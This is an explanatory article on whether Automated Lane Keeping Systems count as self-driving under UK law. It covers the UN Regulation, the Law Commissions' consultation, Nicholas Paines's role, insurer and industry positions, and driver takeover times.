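# The Law Commission, Nicholas Paines KC and whether Automated Lane Keeping Systems count as self-driving

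## What is an Automated Lane Keeping System, and why did its legal label matter?

An Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS) steers a car and controls its speed within one motorway lane for long periods, with no further input from the person in the driving seat. The first version worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which in practice meant in traffic jams. In June 2020 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), through which more than fifty countries agree technical standards for vehicles, adopted a regulation for approving cars with such a system. In August the UK government asked for evidence on whether a car with ALKS would legally count as driving itself.

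Whether ALKS counted as self-driving would settle who pays first after a crash. It might also settle who faces prosecution, because the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission were then working out a new legal regime for automated vehicles. Nicholas Paines KC was the commissioner for public law at the Law Commission of England and Wales. *Automated Vehicles* (2020), the third consultation paper of the two commissions' joint review, has a chapter on ALKS as a case study.

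### What the first systems could do

The technical rules are in UN Regulation 157, the ALKS Regulation. United Nations treaty records date it to 24 June 2020 and its entry into force to 22 January 2021. Its first text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), covers only passenger cars. The system may run only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

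Within those limits the car must stay in its lane, so it cannot overtake, and it may not cross a lane marking even to avoid a collision. In an emergency it can brake at full force and swerve within the lane. It must also keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead, calculated by multiplying its speed by a time gap that grows with speed. At 60 km/h (16.67 metres per second), the gap is 1.6 seconds, so the minimum distance is 26.7 metres.

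The driver switches the system on with a button. It starts only if the driver is belted into the seat and available to take over, the weather and road are suitable, the sensors pass a self-check, and a data recorder is running.

Under the Regulation, a driver counts as "available" if the system has detected two signs of alertness in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. The Commissions' paper slightly overstates this test when it describes the system as checking that the driver is looking ahead. Where the driver is looking matters mainly when they take back control. A driver absorbed in a film on the dashboard screen can therefore pass the test, though one who is asleep should fail.

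SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. ALKS belongs at Level 3, where the system does all the driving but relies on a human to take over when asked.

### From the alert to a stop in lane

A transition demand is the alert for the human to take over. The system issues one for a planned event, such as the car nearing its motorway exit, or for an unplanned event of a kind the designers expect, such as roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. It also issues one if the car or the system has a fault, or if the driver unbuckles, leaves the seat for more than a second or stops showing signs of being available.

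The Regulation and the Department for Transport's *Safe Use of Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS)* (2020), the government's call for evidence, give the usual sequence:

1. A visual signal comes on, along with a sound, a vibration or both, and the display shows hands on a steering wheel. Films, email and anything else unrelated to driving disappear from the built-in screen.
2. If the driver has not responded within four seconds, the warnings escalate. They now have to include something the driver can feel, such as a shaking seat.
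3. The system goes on driving for at least 10 seconds after the demand begins. At 60 km/h the car covers about 167 metres in that time.
4. If there is still no response, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It puts on its hazard lights and slows to a halt in its lane, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, a stop from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 metres.
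5. The system switches off. The car stays where it is, hazard lights flashing, until a human moves it.

The driver can end the sequence at any stage by taking the wheel and paying attention to the road. If there is a severe fault, the car may start to stop before the 10 seconds are up. Pressing the brake pedal with no hands on the wheel triggers a transition demand, though most people would expect it only to slow the car.

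So if the driver does nothing, the car stops in a live motorway lane. The department accepted that this could cause congestion and raise the risk of a collision. The Commissions worried about whether a person who has stopped watching the road can take it all in again in the time allowed.

### What "driving itself" meant in the 2018 Act

Parliament had written the relevant definition two years earlier, in the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*. Section 1 requires the Secretary of State to keep a public list of motor vehicles that are, in the minister's opinion, capable of "safely driving themselves" in at least some circumstances, and that may lawfully be used that way on British roads. Under section 8(1)(a), a vehicle is driving itself when it is running in a mode where no individual controls it and it "does not need to be monitored" by one.

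The phrase "at least some circumstances" is broad, so a car that can handle only motorway queues may still qualify. Control is also fairly easy to judge, since an active ALKS steers and brakes. "Does not need to be monitored" is harder to judge, because it concerns what the human *has* to do, regardless of what they are actually doing.

Section 1 also requires that a car be capable of driving itself "safely". The Commissions pointed out that a car could in theory drive itself dangerously, and so meet section 8 but fail section 1. They added that the two questions tend to merge in practice, because a car that is unsafe unless somebody watches it needs monitoring. The department proposed separate tests for monitoring and control. It also took the view that the minister had no discretion, because the facts about a vehicle either fitted the definition or did not.

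Listing by itself changed only civil claims. Normally a person hurt in a road accident has to show a driver was at fault before that driver's insurer pays. Section 2 removes that step when a listed vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and makes the insurer directly liable.

Suppose a listed car in a motorway queue runs into the van ahead. The van driver can claim from the car's insurer without proving that anyone was careless. So can the person in the car's driving seat, because the section covers injury to an insured person as well as to others. The insurer can then use section 5 to recover the money from anyone else who was liable, most obviously the manufacturer. If the car had the same software but was not on the list, the van driver would have to prove fault.

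The insurance does not cover damage to the listed car itself, and compensation falls if the injured person was partly to blame. The person in charge gets nothing if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it should not have. An insurer may also refuse to pay an insured person whose injury resulted directly from tampering with the software, or from skipping an update they should have known was critical to safety.

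None of this had taken effect when the Commissions published their paper. Section 8 came into force on 21 April 2021, according to the commencement note to the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*.

Criminal law still treated the person in the seat as the driver, and the existing offences were poorly suited to ALKS. A 1986 regulation banned drivers from having a film playing where they could see it. Speeding was a strict liability offence, so it was no clear defence that the system was driving. Stopping on a motorway carriageway was also an offence, with exceptions such as breakdowns and emergencies, so a driver could break the law if the safety fallback in the ALKS Regulation stopped the car there.

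### The review and Nicholas Paines's part in it

The Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV) was a government policy team that reported jointly to the transport and business departments. In 2018 it asked the Commissions to review the law on automated vehicles. The Commissions are permanent law reform bodies, set up under a 1965 Act. They recommend changes, and ministers and Parliament decide whether to make them.

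The review ran for more than three years. The first consultation paper, in November 2018, dealt with safety and liability and drew 178 responses. The second, in October 2019, dealt with passenger services that run without a driver. The third was open for comment from December 2020 to March 2021. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission (2022) published an analysis of the responses to it alongside their final report in January 2022.

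Paines, previously a leading barrister in EU and public law, was in office throughout the review. *Appointment of a Law Commissioner*, a government notice, records his appointment for five years from 18 November 2013 to lead the Law Commission's work on public law. The Law Commission later announced a second term, to 2023, as commissioner for public law and the law in Wales. Alison Young, a Cambridge law professor, was due to replace him on 18 March 2024, according to the Law Commission's notice. He appears as Nicholas Paines QC in documents from the review because Queen's Counsel, the title of senior barristers, became King's Counsel only when Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022.

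Paines was one of those who spoke publicly about the review, but his published statements are general. In a 2019 Law Commission press release, he thanked respondents to the first paper for "thought-provoking and detailed responses". That October, in a Scottish Law Commission release for the second paper, he spoke of the potential of self-driving cars "to revolutionise mass transit". In the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, which accompanied the final report, he described "an unprecedented opportunity to promote public acceptance of automated vehicles". None of these remarks is about ALKS. He was one of the five commissioners for England and Wales, alongside five from Scotland, when the third paper came out, but it would be a stretch to credit him with a personal position on ALKS beyond that.

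The Commissions' views on ALKS are in that paper, mainly in chapters 3 and 4, and in a short overview from January 2021, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *A regulatory framework for automated vehicles*. No separate Law Commission submission has been found to the August 2020 call for evidence or to the April 2021 consultation on changes to the Highway Code, the official guide to road rules. Members of the review team gave the department direct input on its two tests and on its concerns about what a driver should still be responsible for. The Department for Transport's *Rules on safe use of automated vehicles on GB roads*, the 2021 consultation, says the two sides "worked closely" and shared what they learned.

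### Why the Commissions' proposals raised the stakes

In their first paper, the Commissions had proposed a new legal role, the user-in-charge, for the person in the driving seat while the car drives itself. The user-in-charge must be qualified and fit to drive, and must still insure the car and report accidents, but is not legally the driver. Under the December 2020 proposals, a person's role as driver or user-in-charge would depend on whether the car counted as self-driving.

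A user-in-charge could read messages or watch a film on the car's screen. They could not be prosecuted for how the car drove, whether for speeding or causing death by dangerous driving. The Commissions reasoned that the law cannot allow people to stop paying attention and then convict them for doing so. Two thirds of respondents to the first consultation had agreed that the human should not be liable for driving offences while a listed vehicle's system was properly engaged.

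Responsibility would pass to the company that had put the system forward for approval. A regulator could order the company to fix a fault, fine it or withdraw the approval. If a self-driving car wrongly entered a box junction, the company might first get a notice to correct the problem. If it kept happening, the company might then get a fine far above the £130 a human driver would pay.

A person in a car with only driver assistance would have to watch the road and could go to prison after a fatal crash, while a person in a car classed as self-driving could answer email, even if both cars steered and braked in much the same way. Courts in England and Wales imprisoned 3,214 people for causing death or serious injury by driving between 2009 and 2018. A user-in-charge who failed to take over after a transition demand would lose the protection of the self-driving label and have a driver's responsibilities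 again, which mattered a good deal for ALKS.

ALKS was an awkward first case for this scheme. The Commissions had designed the user-in-charge role for more capable systems, at SAE Level 4, where the human takes over at a planned point or after the car has come to a safe stop. With ALKS, the human might have to take over while the car was moving, with 10 seconds' notice. About half of those who responded on Level 3 systems in the first consultation opposed loosening the laws against distracted driving.

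The scheme would also need good evidence of whether a person or the system was driving at a given moment. An ALKS car records the time of each activation, deactivation and transition demand, but the UNECE rules did not require it to record its location. The Commissions thought investigators would need location data too, and said that a vehicle should not be classified as self-driving without it.

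They expected the handling of ALKS to shape regulation for years. Germany had already proposed amending the Regulation to allow lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h, and the UK government was asking whether to permit ALKS at 70 mph.

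## Who thought ALKS was self-driving, and who did not?

The government at first took the provisional view that ALKS was self-driving. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport turned the definition in the 2018 Act into two tests and found that the ALKS Regulation passed both. The Association of British Insurers (ABI) and Thatcham Research, a vehicle safety centre that runs the ABI's system for rating cars by insurance risk, thought that treating ALKS as self-driving would endanger lives. The Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders (SMMT), the car industry's trade body, wanted every approved ALKS car listed as self-driving without further checks.

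### The two tests and Annex A

A car passes the control test if no individual controls its speed, acceleration, braking, gears or steering. This test caused little argument.

The monitoring test has five criteria. A car that can safely meet all five with no human watching does not need monitoring. In Annex A of the call for evidence, the department set each criterion beside clauses of the ALKS Regulation and the evidence that approval would require:

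| Criterion | Main clauses cited | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with road traffic rules | Obey the traffic rules of the country of operation (5.1.2) | Audit of safety documents, manufacturer's declaration, drive on real roads |
| Avoid collisions that a competent and careful driver could avoid | Cause no foreseeable and preventable collision (5.1.1); stop for a blocked lane (5.2.4); react to cars braking or cutting in (5.2.5) | Audit, physical test of stopping, road drive |
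| Treat other road users with reasonable consideration | Adjust to vehicles alongside (5.2.2); keep a safe distance from the one ahead (5.2.3.3) | Audit, physical test of sensor range, road drive |
| Stay out of positions where it would cause a collision | Recognise every situation that calls for a handover (5.4.1) and leave enough time for it (5.4.2) | Audit, check of the alerts, road drive |
| Recognise when it is outside the conditions it was designed for | Start only in suitable conditions, and issue a transition demand when they end (6.2.3) | Audit, road drive |

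The first row shows the weakness of the method. It matches the criterion that the car obeys traffic rules with a clause instructing it to obey traffic rules. This shows that the Regulation sets the right requirement, but whether a particular car can meet it depends on the evidence, which the Commissions found thin. A manufacturer did not have to list the traffic laws of each of the 56 countries where the Regulation might apply, or explain how the car would follow them. One drive in one country was enough, and the authority approving the car might know nothing about British rules.

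The second row has a different problem. The Regulation gives detailed formulae for three situations, drawn from Japanese studies of real driving: a car cutting in, a car suddenly leaving the lane ahead, and a car ahead braking hard. In other situations, the system should do at least as well as a competent and careful human. But paragraph 5.2.5.4 says that it may not fully manage this, and Annex A quotes the standard without that caveat. The Commissions' example of where a system might fall short was a pedestrian half hidden by a car in the next lane, whom a careful driver would easily recognise but a machine might not.

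This criterion also drew more comments than any other in the tests. Some respondents asked who the "competent and careful driver" was supposed to be, some wanted machines to be safer than people, and others thought the standard could not be met.

The department considered ALKS self-driving, but said it could reach a final view only after changes to motorway law and the Highway Code.

### A police car, a motorcyclist and an overhead sign

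The department had its own doubts about three situations in which British drivers have a legal duty to act but an ALKS might not detect the need. In all three, the person in the driving seat is not watching the road.

In the first scenario, a police officer notices a faulty brake light, pulls in behind the ALKS car and switches on the blue lights. The car cannot pull over by itself, but it could issue a transition demand if it detected the police car. However, the Regulation did not explicitly require rear-facing sensors. Mercedes-Benz said that its own system, Drive Pilot, uses microphones as well as cameras to detect emergency vehicles and then asks the human to drive. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, suggested that the police car could send the system a message over the air. Other respondents wanted compulsory audio sensors at the rear.

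More respondents doubted (44%) than agreed (26%) that the 10 seconds allowed for taking over was fast enough for a police stop. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (2020) thought 10 seconds was fast enough, because any driver in heavy traffic needs a few seconds to respond safely, but said the lack of rear sensors appeared to be an oversight.

The Faculty of Advocates, the professional body for Scotland's barristers, raised another problem with the lack of rear sensors, besides police stops, in its answers to the Department for Transport's *Safe use of Automated Lane Keeping System* (2020). A human driver would see a tailgater in the mirror and could move out of the way. An ALKS with no rear sensors would neither detect the tailgater nor alert anybody. The Faculty therefore thought a car with such a system was no more an automated vehicle than one with cruise control.

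The second scenario involves a motorcyclist filtering between lanes. Traffic speeds up, and a minor collision with the ALKS car knocks her into the road. The law requires a driver to stop. The Regulation requires the system to stop after a "detectable collision", but it set no standard for which collisions the system must detect. Crash recorders of the time responded to sharp deceleration, but hitting something as light as a motorcycle may barely slow a car.

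Reed Mobility, a consultancy, expected systems to detect collisions by combining proximity sensors with readings of the car's own movement. Others suggested impact sensors, cameras or a mesh of sensors over the car's whole body. Distinguishing collisions from other bumps was harder, because hitting a pothole and clipping a motorcycle can produce similar sensor readings, and a car that stops for every pothole is also a hazard. The SMMT thought the person in the seat would probably notice even light contact.

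This relies heavily on someone who may be watching a film. The Faculty pointed out that a driver is liable for failing to stop only if they know there has been a collision, and that this knowledge would be hard to prove against someone with no duty to watch the road. If an ALKS car does not stop after a light impact, the obvious risk is that the next vehicle hits the fallen rider. About 69% of respondents saw risks in not stopping after such impacts, and 11% did not.

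The third scenario is a temporary 30 mph limit, shown on a gantry above the road after an accident. The first ALKS could travel at 37 mph, so a car that missed the sign could break the limit. Approval tests had to confirm that the sensors reached 46 metres ahead and covered the full width of the lanes on either side. They did not have to check whether the sensors could see upwards.

The Commissions noted that technology for reading signs was already being introduced in cars, and that EU law was due to require it for speed assistance by July 2022. But speed assistance only warns a driver who is supposed to be paying attention, so it is weak evidence that a car can read signs reliably with nobody checking. Many respondents preferred to send speed limits straight to the car, from transmitters on the gantries or from a live national database. There was some doubt that Britain had the technology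 to do this.

A good ALKS might handle all three situations, but in 2020 the Commissions were not certain that every ALKS would. This doubt was a problem for one option in the call for evidence, under which the minister's list would refer to the ALKS Regulation. Every approved car would then count as self-driving, even if it met only the minimum requirements. The government later decided that every ALKS car could handle all three situations and was required to do so.

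### The insurers' case against listing

The insurers compared ALKS with an attentive driver on a British motorway. Thatcham Research's *Government urged to revise Automated Lane Keeping System plans* (2020) describes three hazards. A driver would change lanes to avoid debris, but an ALKS might not detect it and might drive on. If a pedestrian stepped out from a broken-down vehicle, a driver would slow down or move over, but an ALKS has to stay in its lane. If a red X closed the lane, an ALKS might miss the sign and break the law, or recognise it and stop underneath, creating a new hazard.

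In their joint response to the department, the ABI and Thatcham said ALKS clearly met only 2 of the 12 requirements for safe automated driving that insurers had published in 2019. The two were "Location Specific" and "Starting Automation", which fits a system that runs only on certain roads and starts only after a series of checks. They wanted ALKS to be classed as assisted driving, with a driver who stays alert, rather than banned.

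Automotive World reported that they later set out four conditions for calling ALKS automated. The car must be able to change lanes to avoid an incident. It must find a safe place at the side of the road instead of stopping in a live lane. An independent body must confirm that the car recognises UK road signs. Data showing who was in charge at the time of an incident must be available remotely through a neutral server. The first version of the Regulation did not let the car leave its lane, so no ALKS built to that version could have met the first condition.

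Some of the insurers' evidence was weaker than it sounded. They cited 11 serious accidents caused by debris on motorways in 2019 and 70 caused by cars in closed lanes, but those accidents happened in ordinary traffic and were not failures of ALKS. Nobody could test an approved car, because the Regulation was not yet in force. The insurers reasoned from the sensors in existing driver assistance systems, and often from a speed of 70 mph, which the government was considering. Those sensors have a range of about 120 metres, which a car covers in about four seconds at 70 mph but about seven at 37 mph.

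The closed lane is their best example. Better sensors would help the car recognise the red X, but a car that cannot change lanes still needs a human to move it out of the closed lane.

### The manufacturers' case for listing

The SMMT based its legal argument on the words "at least some circumstances" in the 2018 Act's definition. It argued that every car approved under the Regulation meets this definition, because an ALKS is designed to drive itself safely in slow motorway traffic. On this reading, an ALKS need not do everything a human driver can, provided that it is safe within its limits.

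The SMMT's practical argument was about trade. Manufacturers design cars for global markets, and the SMMT said they would face a "patchwork" of national rules if each country added its own tests to the international ones. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, similarly says that going beyond newer UN rules on automated driving risks "fragmentation and confusion" and would deter companies from investing in Britain.

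The industry also pointed to safety. When the call for evidence opened, SMMT (2020) quoted its chief executive, Mike Hawes, as saying that autonomous vehicle technologies would help prevent 47,000 serious accidents and save 3,900 lives over the next decade. Hawes was talking about all these technologies, of which ALKS was the latest, and a system confined to motorway traffic jams can hardly account for much of that total.

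The SMMT accepted that the Regulation did not explicitly require ALKS to detect emergency vehicles, and it wanted the person in the seat to stay vigilant for them. That vigilance is hard to reconcile with a car that "does not need to be monitored".

The Commissions were uneasy about automatic listing for another reason, which was that Britain would need a new way to police how a car drove if the human was no longer responsible for it. They provisionally proposed a national decision on whether each system was safe enough, so only some ALKS might qualify as self-driving.

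### Was Annex A an assessment at all?

The Faculty of Advocates objected to how the department had reached its answer. In its view, Annex A did not appear to be an assessment. The department had listed beside each criterion the clauses that seemed relevant to it. A table made that way can hardly show that ALKS fails a criterion, because it leaves out clauses that count against ALKS, such as the concession in paragraph 5.2.5.4. The Faculty wanted the department to set out all the legal and technical requirements systematically, and then show which criteria would secure compliance with them.

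The Faculty also thought the department had confused law with guidance. The Highway Code influences what courts expect of a reasonable driver, but it does not determine legal duties. If listing depended on following the Code, a manufacturer might be liable for something that would not make a human driver liable. This distinction changed the Faculty's answer on the police car. The statute says a driver must stop when told to, and the Faculty thought a driver who stopped within 10 seconds had complied.

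Other respondents said it was too early to decide. Reed Mobility wanted more research into how ALKS performed before anyone called it true automated driving. WMG wanted UK guidance on what counted as a "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collision. Joseph Smyth of WMG, who worked on a response with the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, said there was no consensus on how best to monitor a driver's state in real conditions. The University of Warwick quotes him as advising the government to fund research into minimum standards. Assuring Autonomy said the Regulation required no test of the machine learning in the system.

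### How the responses split

The department received 186 responses, 104 from individuals and 82 from organisations. The Department for Transport published these figures in April 2021:

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about automatic listing? | 41% | 33% | 10% | 16% |
| Are the two tests a reasonable framework? | 40% | 28% | 9% | 23% |
| Agree with the preliminary assessment in Annex A? | 31% | 28% | 17% | 24% |

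Of the respondents, 41% had concerns about automatic listing, though the department called them "the majority of respondents" in its summary. They were a majority, about 55%, only if you exclude everyone who answered "don't know" or didn't answer. Based on Annex A, the two sides were about six responses apart.

These people and organisations chose to reply, so the percentages don't measure what the public or the industry thought. A trade body for the whole car industry counted the same as one motorist. The responses were also not all independent, since some of those who objected to automatic listing quoted the insurers' position paper.

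Being concerned about automatic listing also did not mean believing that ALKS could not drive itself. Mills & Reeve (2020), a law firm, welcomed ALKS on motorways but said it had concerns. It asked who would count as driving if a person grabbed the wheel just as the car was slowing down after an unanswered alert, and then crashed. The British Vehicle Rental and Leasing Association, in its *Consultation response on Automated Lane Keeping Systems*, was worried about who would be liable for a crash in a hired car. The Faculty of Advocates ticked "No", although it criticised Annex A and had doubts about cars without rear sensors.

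## Can someone who is not watching the road be expected to take over?

The Commissions thought someone who is not watching the road could be expected to take over if the car gives them a clear alert and enough time to act on it. They did not think the person could be relied on to spot a problem without an alert. So they could accept some ALKS cars as self-driving but reject the SMMT's idea that the person in the seat should stay vigilant for police cars.

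### Why people are bad at watching machines

Chapter 4 of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's December 2020 paper begins with research on how people behave when they have little to do. People find it harder to watch a task than to do it, and the less they have to do, the more likely they are to become drowsy or distracted. After a long run without trouble, they also come to trust the machine, even if they have been told it is unsafe. In 2018 a driver on an English motorway moved into the passenger seat while a driver assistance system kept the car moving at 40 mph. He was convicted of dangerous driving and described himself as "the unlucky one who got caught".

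A better system can therefore make a car more dangerous, at least for a while. Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk, whom the Commissions quoted, argued in 2019 that human supervisors become less reliable as the automation fails less often. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 100 hours, and an alert driver catches 99 of every 100 mistakes. One mistake gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then improve the system so that it makes a mistake only once in 1,000 hours, but the driver is now bored and catches only 80 in 100. One mistake gets through every 5,000 hours, twice as often as before. (These numbers are only an illustration, and the Commissions' own graph of this "dip" in safety was theoretical too.)

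The dip lies between systems that help an attentive driver and cars that can drive themselves safely. The Commissions accepted that the law cannot stop people losing concentration, but thought it could at least make clear whether they have to watch the road. They therefore wanted one definition of self-driving for both civil and criminal law.

### Monitoring and receptivity

The 2018 Act does not define "monitored", so the Commissions used SAE's engineering definitions. SAE distinguishes monitoring from receptivity, which is the ability to reliably turn your attention to a signal. A person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having been monitoring it.

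SAE lists three things a person might monitor: the road, the condition of the vehicle and the performance of the driving system. The Commissions proposed that a car is not self-driving if the person has to watch any of them. A car can still be self-driving if the person has to answer a transition demand, because a person can be receptive to a strong alert while doing something else.

Receptivity is an awkward legal duty because it is a state of mind. An observer can only see behaviour that rules it out, such as wearing noise-cancelling headphones. The Commissions also pointed out that organisations with fire alarms hold fire drills because people need to know what an alarm means and may need to practise responding. The Institute for Transport Studies at the University of Leeds later similarly suggested special training and licensing for drivers, with a chance to try a takeover in a controlled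 setting.

The Commissions set three conditions for a transition demand:

1. It cuts off any use of the screen that has nothing to do with driving.
2. It gives clear visual, audio and haptic signals. A haptic signal is one the person can feel, such as a tug on the seat belt.
3. It gives the person enough time to gain "situational awareness", meaning a grasp of what is happening around the car.

The screen condition has an obvious gap because a car can blank its own screen, but a film on the driver's phone will carry on playing. *Automated Vehicles Consultation Paper 3* (2022), the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's full analysis of responses, reports that Transport for London was among those who worried about phones. The ABI and Thatcham wanted a public list of permitted activities and compulsory driver monitoring to stop people sleeping.

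The signals matter most to deaf drivers. About 11 million people in the UK have some hearing loss, and even profoundly deaf people can hold a car licence. A deaf person reading a book could miss a demand made only through a dashboard light and a sound. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission were concerned that the ALKS Regulation allowed this, since it requires "an optical and in addition an acoustic and/or haptic warning signal". They also said in their shorter summary that the Regulation did not absolutely require a signal through touch.

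They were right about the start of the demand, but left out the rule that it must include a haptic signal once it escalates after four seconds. A deaf driver who is not looking at the dashboard could therefore lose the first four of the 10 seconds, during which the car travels 67 metres at 60 km/h. A manufacturer could prevent this delay by shaking the seat from the start, and the Commissions expected ALKS cars to use all three kinds of signal anyway. Consultees overwhelmingly wanted self-driving features that deaf people could use. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers said every system should have haptic signals, not just those in specially adapted cars.

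### Is 10 seconds enough?

The Commissions said the time allowed for taking over should be at least 10 seconds and declined to be more exact. Several studies had found 10 seconds sufficient, but the findings were inconsistent. The time a person needs varies with the traffic, the light and how absorbing their other activity is. The Commissions also cited a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies of takeover time, and warned that users with longer to respond may put down what they are doing only at the last moment, so their awareness might increase much less than the warning time does.

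In three studies cited by the ABI and Thatcham, drivers typically took back the controls within a few seconds but needed 15 to 40 seconds to understand the traffic well enough to make a correct evasive decision. At a steady 60 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres in 10 seconds, 250 metres in 15 and 667 metres in 40.

Those distances can mislead, because the system is still driving during the 10 seconds. If the person does nothing, it brings the car to a controlled stop. The insurers' evidence is more worrying for someone who grabs the wheel after three seconds without knowing what is in the next lane. The Regulation requires a check on where drivers are looking when they take back control, but a person can look at a road without understanding what is happening on it. In a slow queue they may only have to follow the car in front, but if the system issued the demand because of roadworks or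 a fallen load, they have to decide quickly what to do.

In April 2021, the Department for Transport published a research review by TRL, a transport research organisation. That July, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission reported that the review cited literature suggesting 10 seconds was adequate, but found no single accepted takeover time. Results varied with the traffic, the design of the warning, what the driver was doing instead of watching the road, and the driver's age, experience and skill. A takeover time that suits most people in a study could still be too short for a tired or elderly driver at night in bad conditions.

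In the third consultation, 28 respondents raised concerns about the time allowed. The hardest to answer came from DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, which thought nobody could regain awareness in 10 seconds unless they had already been monitoring the road to some extent. It concluded that a system giving so little notice should be classed as driver assistance. If the firm was right about the time, its conclusion is hard to reject, because the car would need monitoring in the sense that the 2018 Act rules out for self-driving vehicles.

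A car fails the Commissions' test if its demand to take over gives the driver too little time, but the Commissions left it to others to decide how much time is enough. Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, wanted to keep any minimum time out of the legal definition, so that the minimum could change with the evidence. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering company, suggested that the time could depend on the reason for the demand, with longer for heavy rain than for a pedestrian on the motorway. That makes sense for the car, but a confused driver most needs time when there is a pedestrian on the road.

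### What should the person notice without an alert?

The SMMT called for vigilance about "extraordinary external conditions" in general, not just emergency vehicles, and wanted the Highway Code to cover them. SAE asked for less. Under its definition of Level 3, the person does not have to watch the road but must respond to an evident failure of the vehicle, such as a broken suspension component or a sudden tyre blowout, even if there is no alert.

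The Commissions had "grave reservations" about all such duties and were surprised by the one concerning blowouts. Even drivers who are fully engaged often panic and brake hard, which is about the worst thing to do. In the United States, more than 700 people died in incidents involving blowouts in 2017. The Commissions feared that somebody who looks up from their messages to find the car swerving would do even worse. They preferred to prevent blowouts with tyre pressure sensors and, if one happened, to let the system keep the car steady as it slowed.

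Other suggestions included a person throwing rocks from a motorway bridge. A user who is not watching the road is unlikely to see that person. If they do see a rock falling, they might need to brake, swerve or accelerate, and would have no time to work out which.

It is more reasonable to expect a response to sirens and collisions, because a person absorbed in a film might hear them. But a duty to respond to noise would exclude deaf users and require a ban on loud music, and the Commissions doubted that such limits were workable. They preferred WMG's argument that a manufacturer may decide its system cannot handle emergency vehicles, but the system must then detect them and hand over control. The UN later amended the Regulation to clarify how ALKS should respond to emergency vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, an online record of the Regulation's versions.

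More broadly, the Commissions worried that manufacturers could blame users for a system's failures. Terms like "extraordinary external conditions" were not based on research into what people can notice, and they could stretch to cover almost anything a system failed to handle. The Commissions proposed that a self-driving car must be safe enough even if the user responds to nothing except a clear and timely transition demand. They did not require the car to cope with every event, such as a meteor strike, which is too unlikely to plan for, or a collapsing bridge, which even a good driver cannot do much about.

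The SMMT accepted the principle but thought the wording went too far, giving the example of a small fire in the cabin. The driving system might work perfectly and issue no demand, yet anyone would expect the user to smell smoke, pull over and deal with it. This is a good example, but it weakens the proposal less than it first seems to, because the Commissions left users free to take over whenever they liked. Their test only stops a manufacturer from relying on an unprompted takeover to make the car safe.

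Most consultees agreed with the whole package on monitoring, transition demands and other events. Fifty said yes, six said no and 30 gave some other answer. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission put the total at 84, although these figures add up to 86. The ABI and Thatcham opposed listing ALKS but agreed with the Commissions on this point. They said a duty to respond to "extraordinary external conditions" was incompatible with letting people do other things.

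Germany and Japan had chosen differently. German law lets drivers turn away from the traffic but requires them to stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, or ready to perceive. They must take over when the system prompts them or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using it no longer hold. Members of the Bundesrat, the upper house of parliament, debated what counts as obvious, with important road signs and bad weather among the examples. The Commissions thought a car used on these terms would still need monitoring and so would not be self-driving under the 2018 Act.

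Japan's 2019 reforms relaxed the ban on phones and screens in certain conditions, but drivers still had to be able to recognise immediately when the car or its surroundings were no longer suitable. Professor Imai of Hosei University criticised this requirement as a duty of continuous monitoring that SAE Level 3 does not impose.

In both countries the person legally remains the driver while the system is on, so their governments could allow Level 3 cars without deciding whether anyone had stopped driving. Britain could not avoid deciding this, because of its definition combined with the Commissions' plan to remove the user's criminal liability.

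### Stopping in a live lane

If the person ignores the demand, the first ALKS stops where it is. The ABI and Thatcham warned in 2019 that stopping in a live lane carries a clear risk of a serious rear-end collision. They were especially worried about traffic jams that clear, because traffic moving at 50 km/h can speed up to 100 km/h in less than the 45 seconds that some researchers thought a driver needed to refocus properly on driving. They therefore said ALKS failed their requirement for ending automation safely.

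In 2018 the Commissions planned for unplanned takeovers to happen only after the car had stopped in a "minimal risk condition". They dropped this plan because the ALKS Regulation relied on a person taking over while the car was moving. It is therefore fair to ask whether they fitted the legal test to the technology, but they also gave three reasons for not requiring a safe stop at the roadside.

The engineering distinction between Level 3 and Level 4 is vague. A Level 4 car is supposed to differ by being able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help. SAE describes this only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and accepts that the car may stop in its current path. Some Level 3 cars can also do this, so a regulator could struggle to tell the two levels apart.

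Even a Level 4 car may stop in its lane after a rare, catastrophic failure, such as the loss of both main and backup power.

There was also no agreement about what counts as a safe stop on a motorway. Some British motorways have no hard shoulder. The government advised drivers who could not reach a refuge to move into the left-hand lane and put on their hazard lights, which still leaves them in live traffic.

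These are good reasons for not making a roadside stop the definition of self-driving, but they are a weaker defence of ALKS. The driver in the government's advice can at least move to the left-hand lane, while the first ALKS could not change lanes and might stop in the middle of the carriageway. According to GlobalAutoRegs, amendments in force from January 2023 added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, and raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h, at which a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds.

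A substantial minority of consultees still wanted the car to be able to stop safely out of traffic. The RAC Foundation, a motoring research charity, suggested that the car might drive itself to the next service area or exit. AXA UK feared that accepting Level 3 cars as automated would entrench misconceptions about what they could do. Mobileye, a driving technology company owned by Intel, said the user should take over only once the car had reached a minimal risk condition, much as the Commissions had proposed in 2018.

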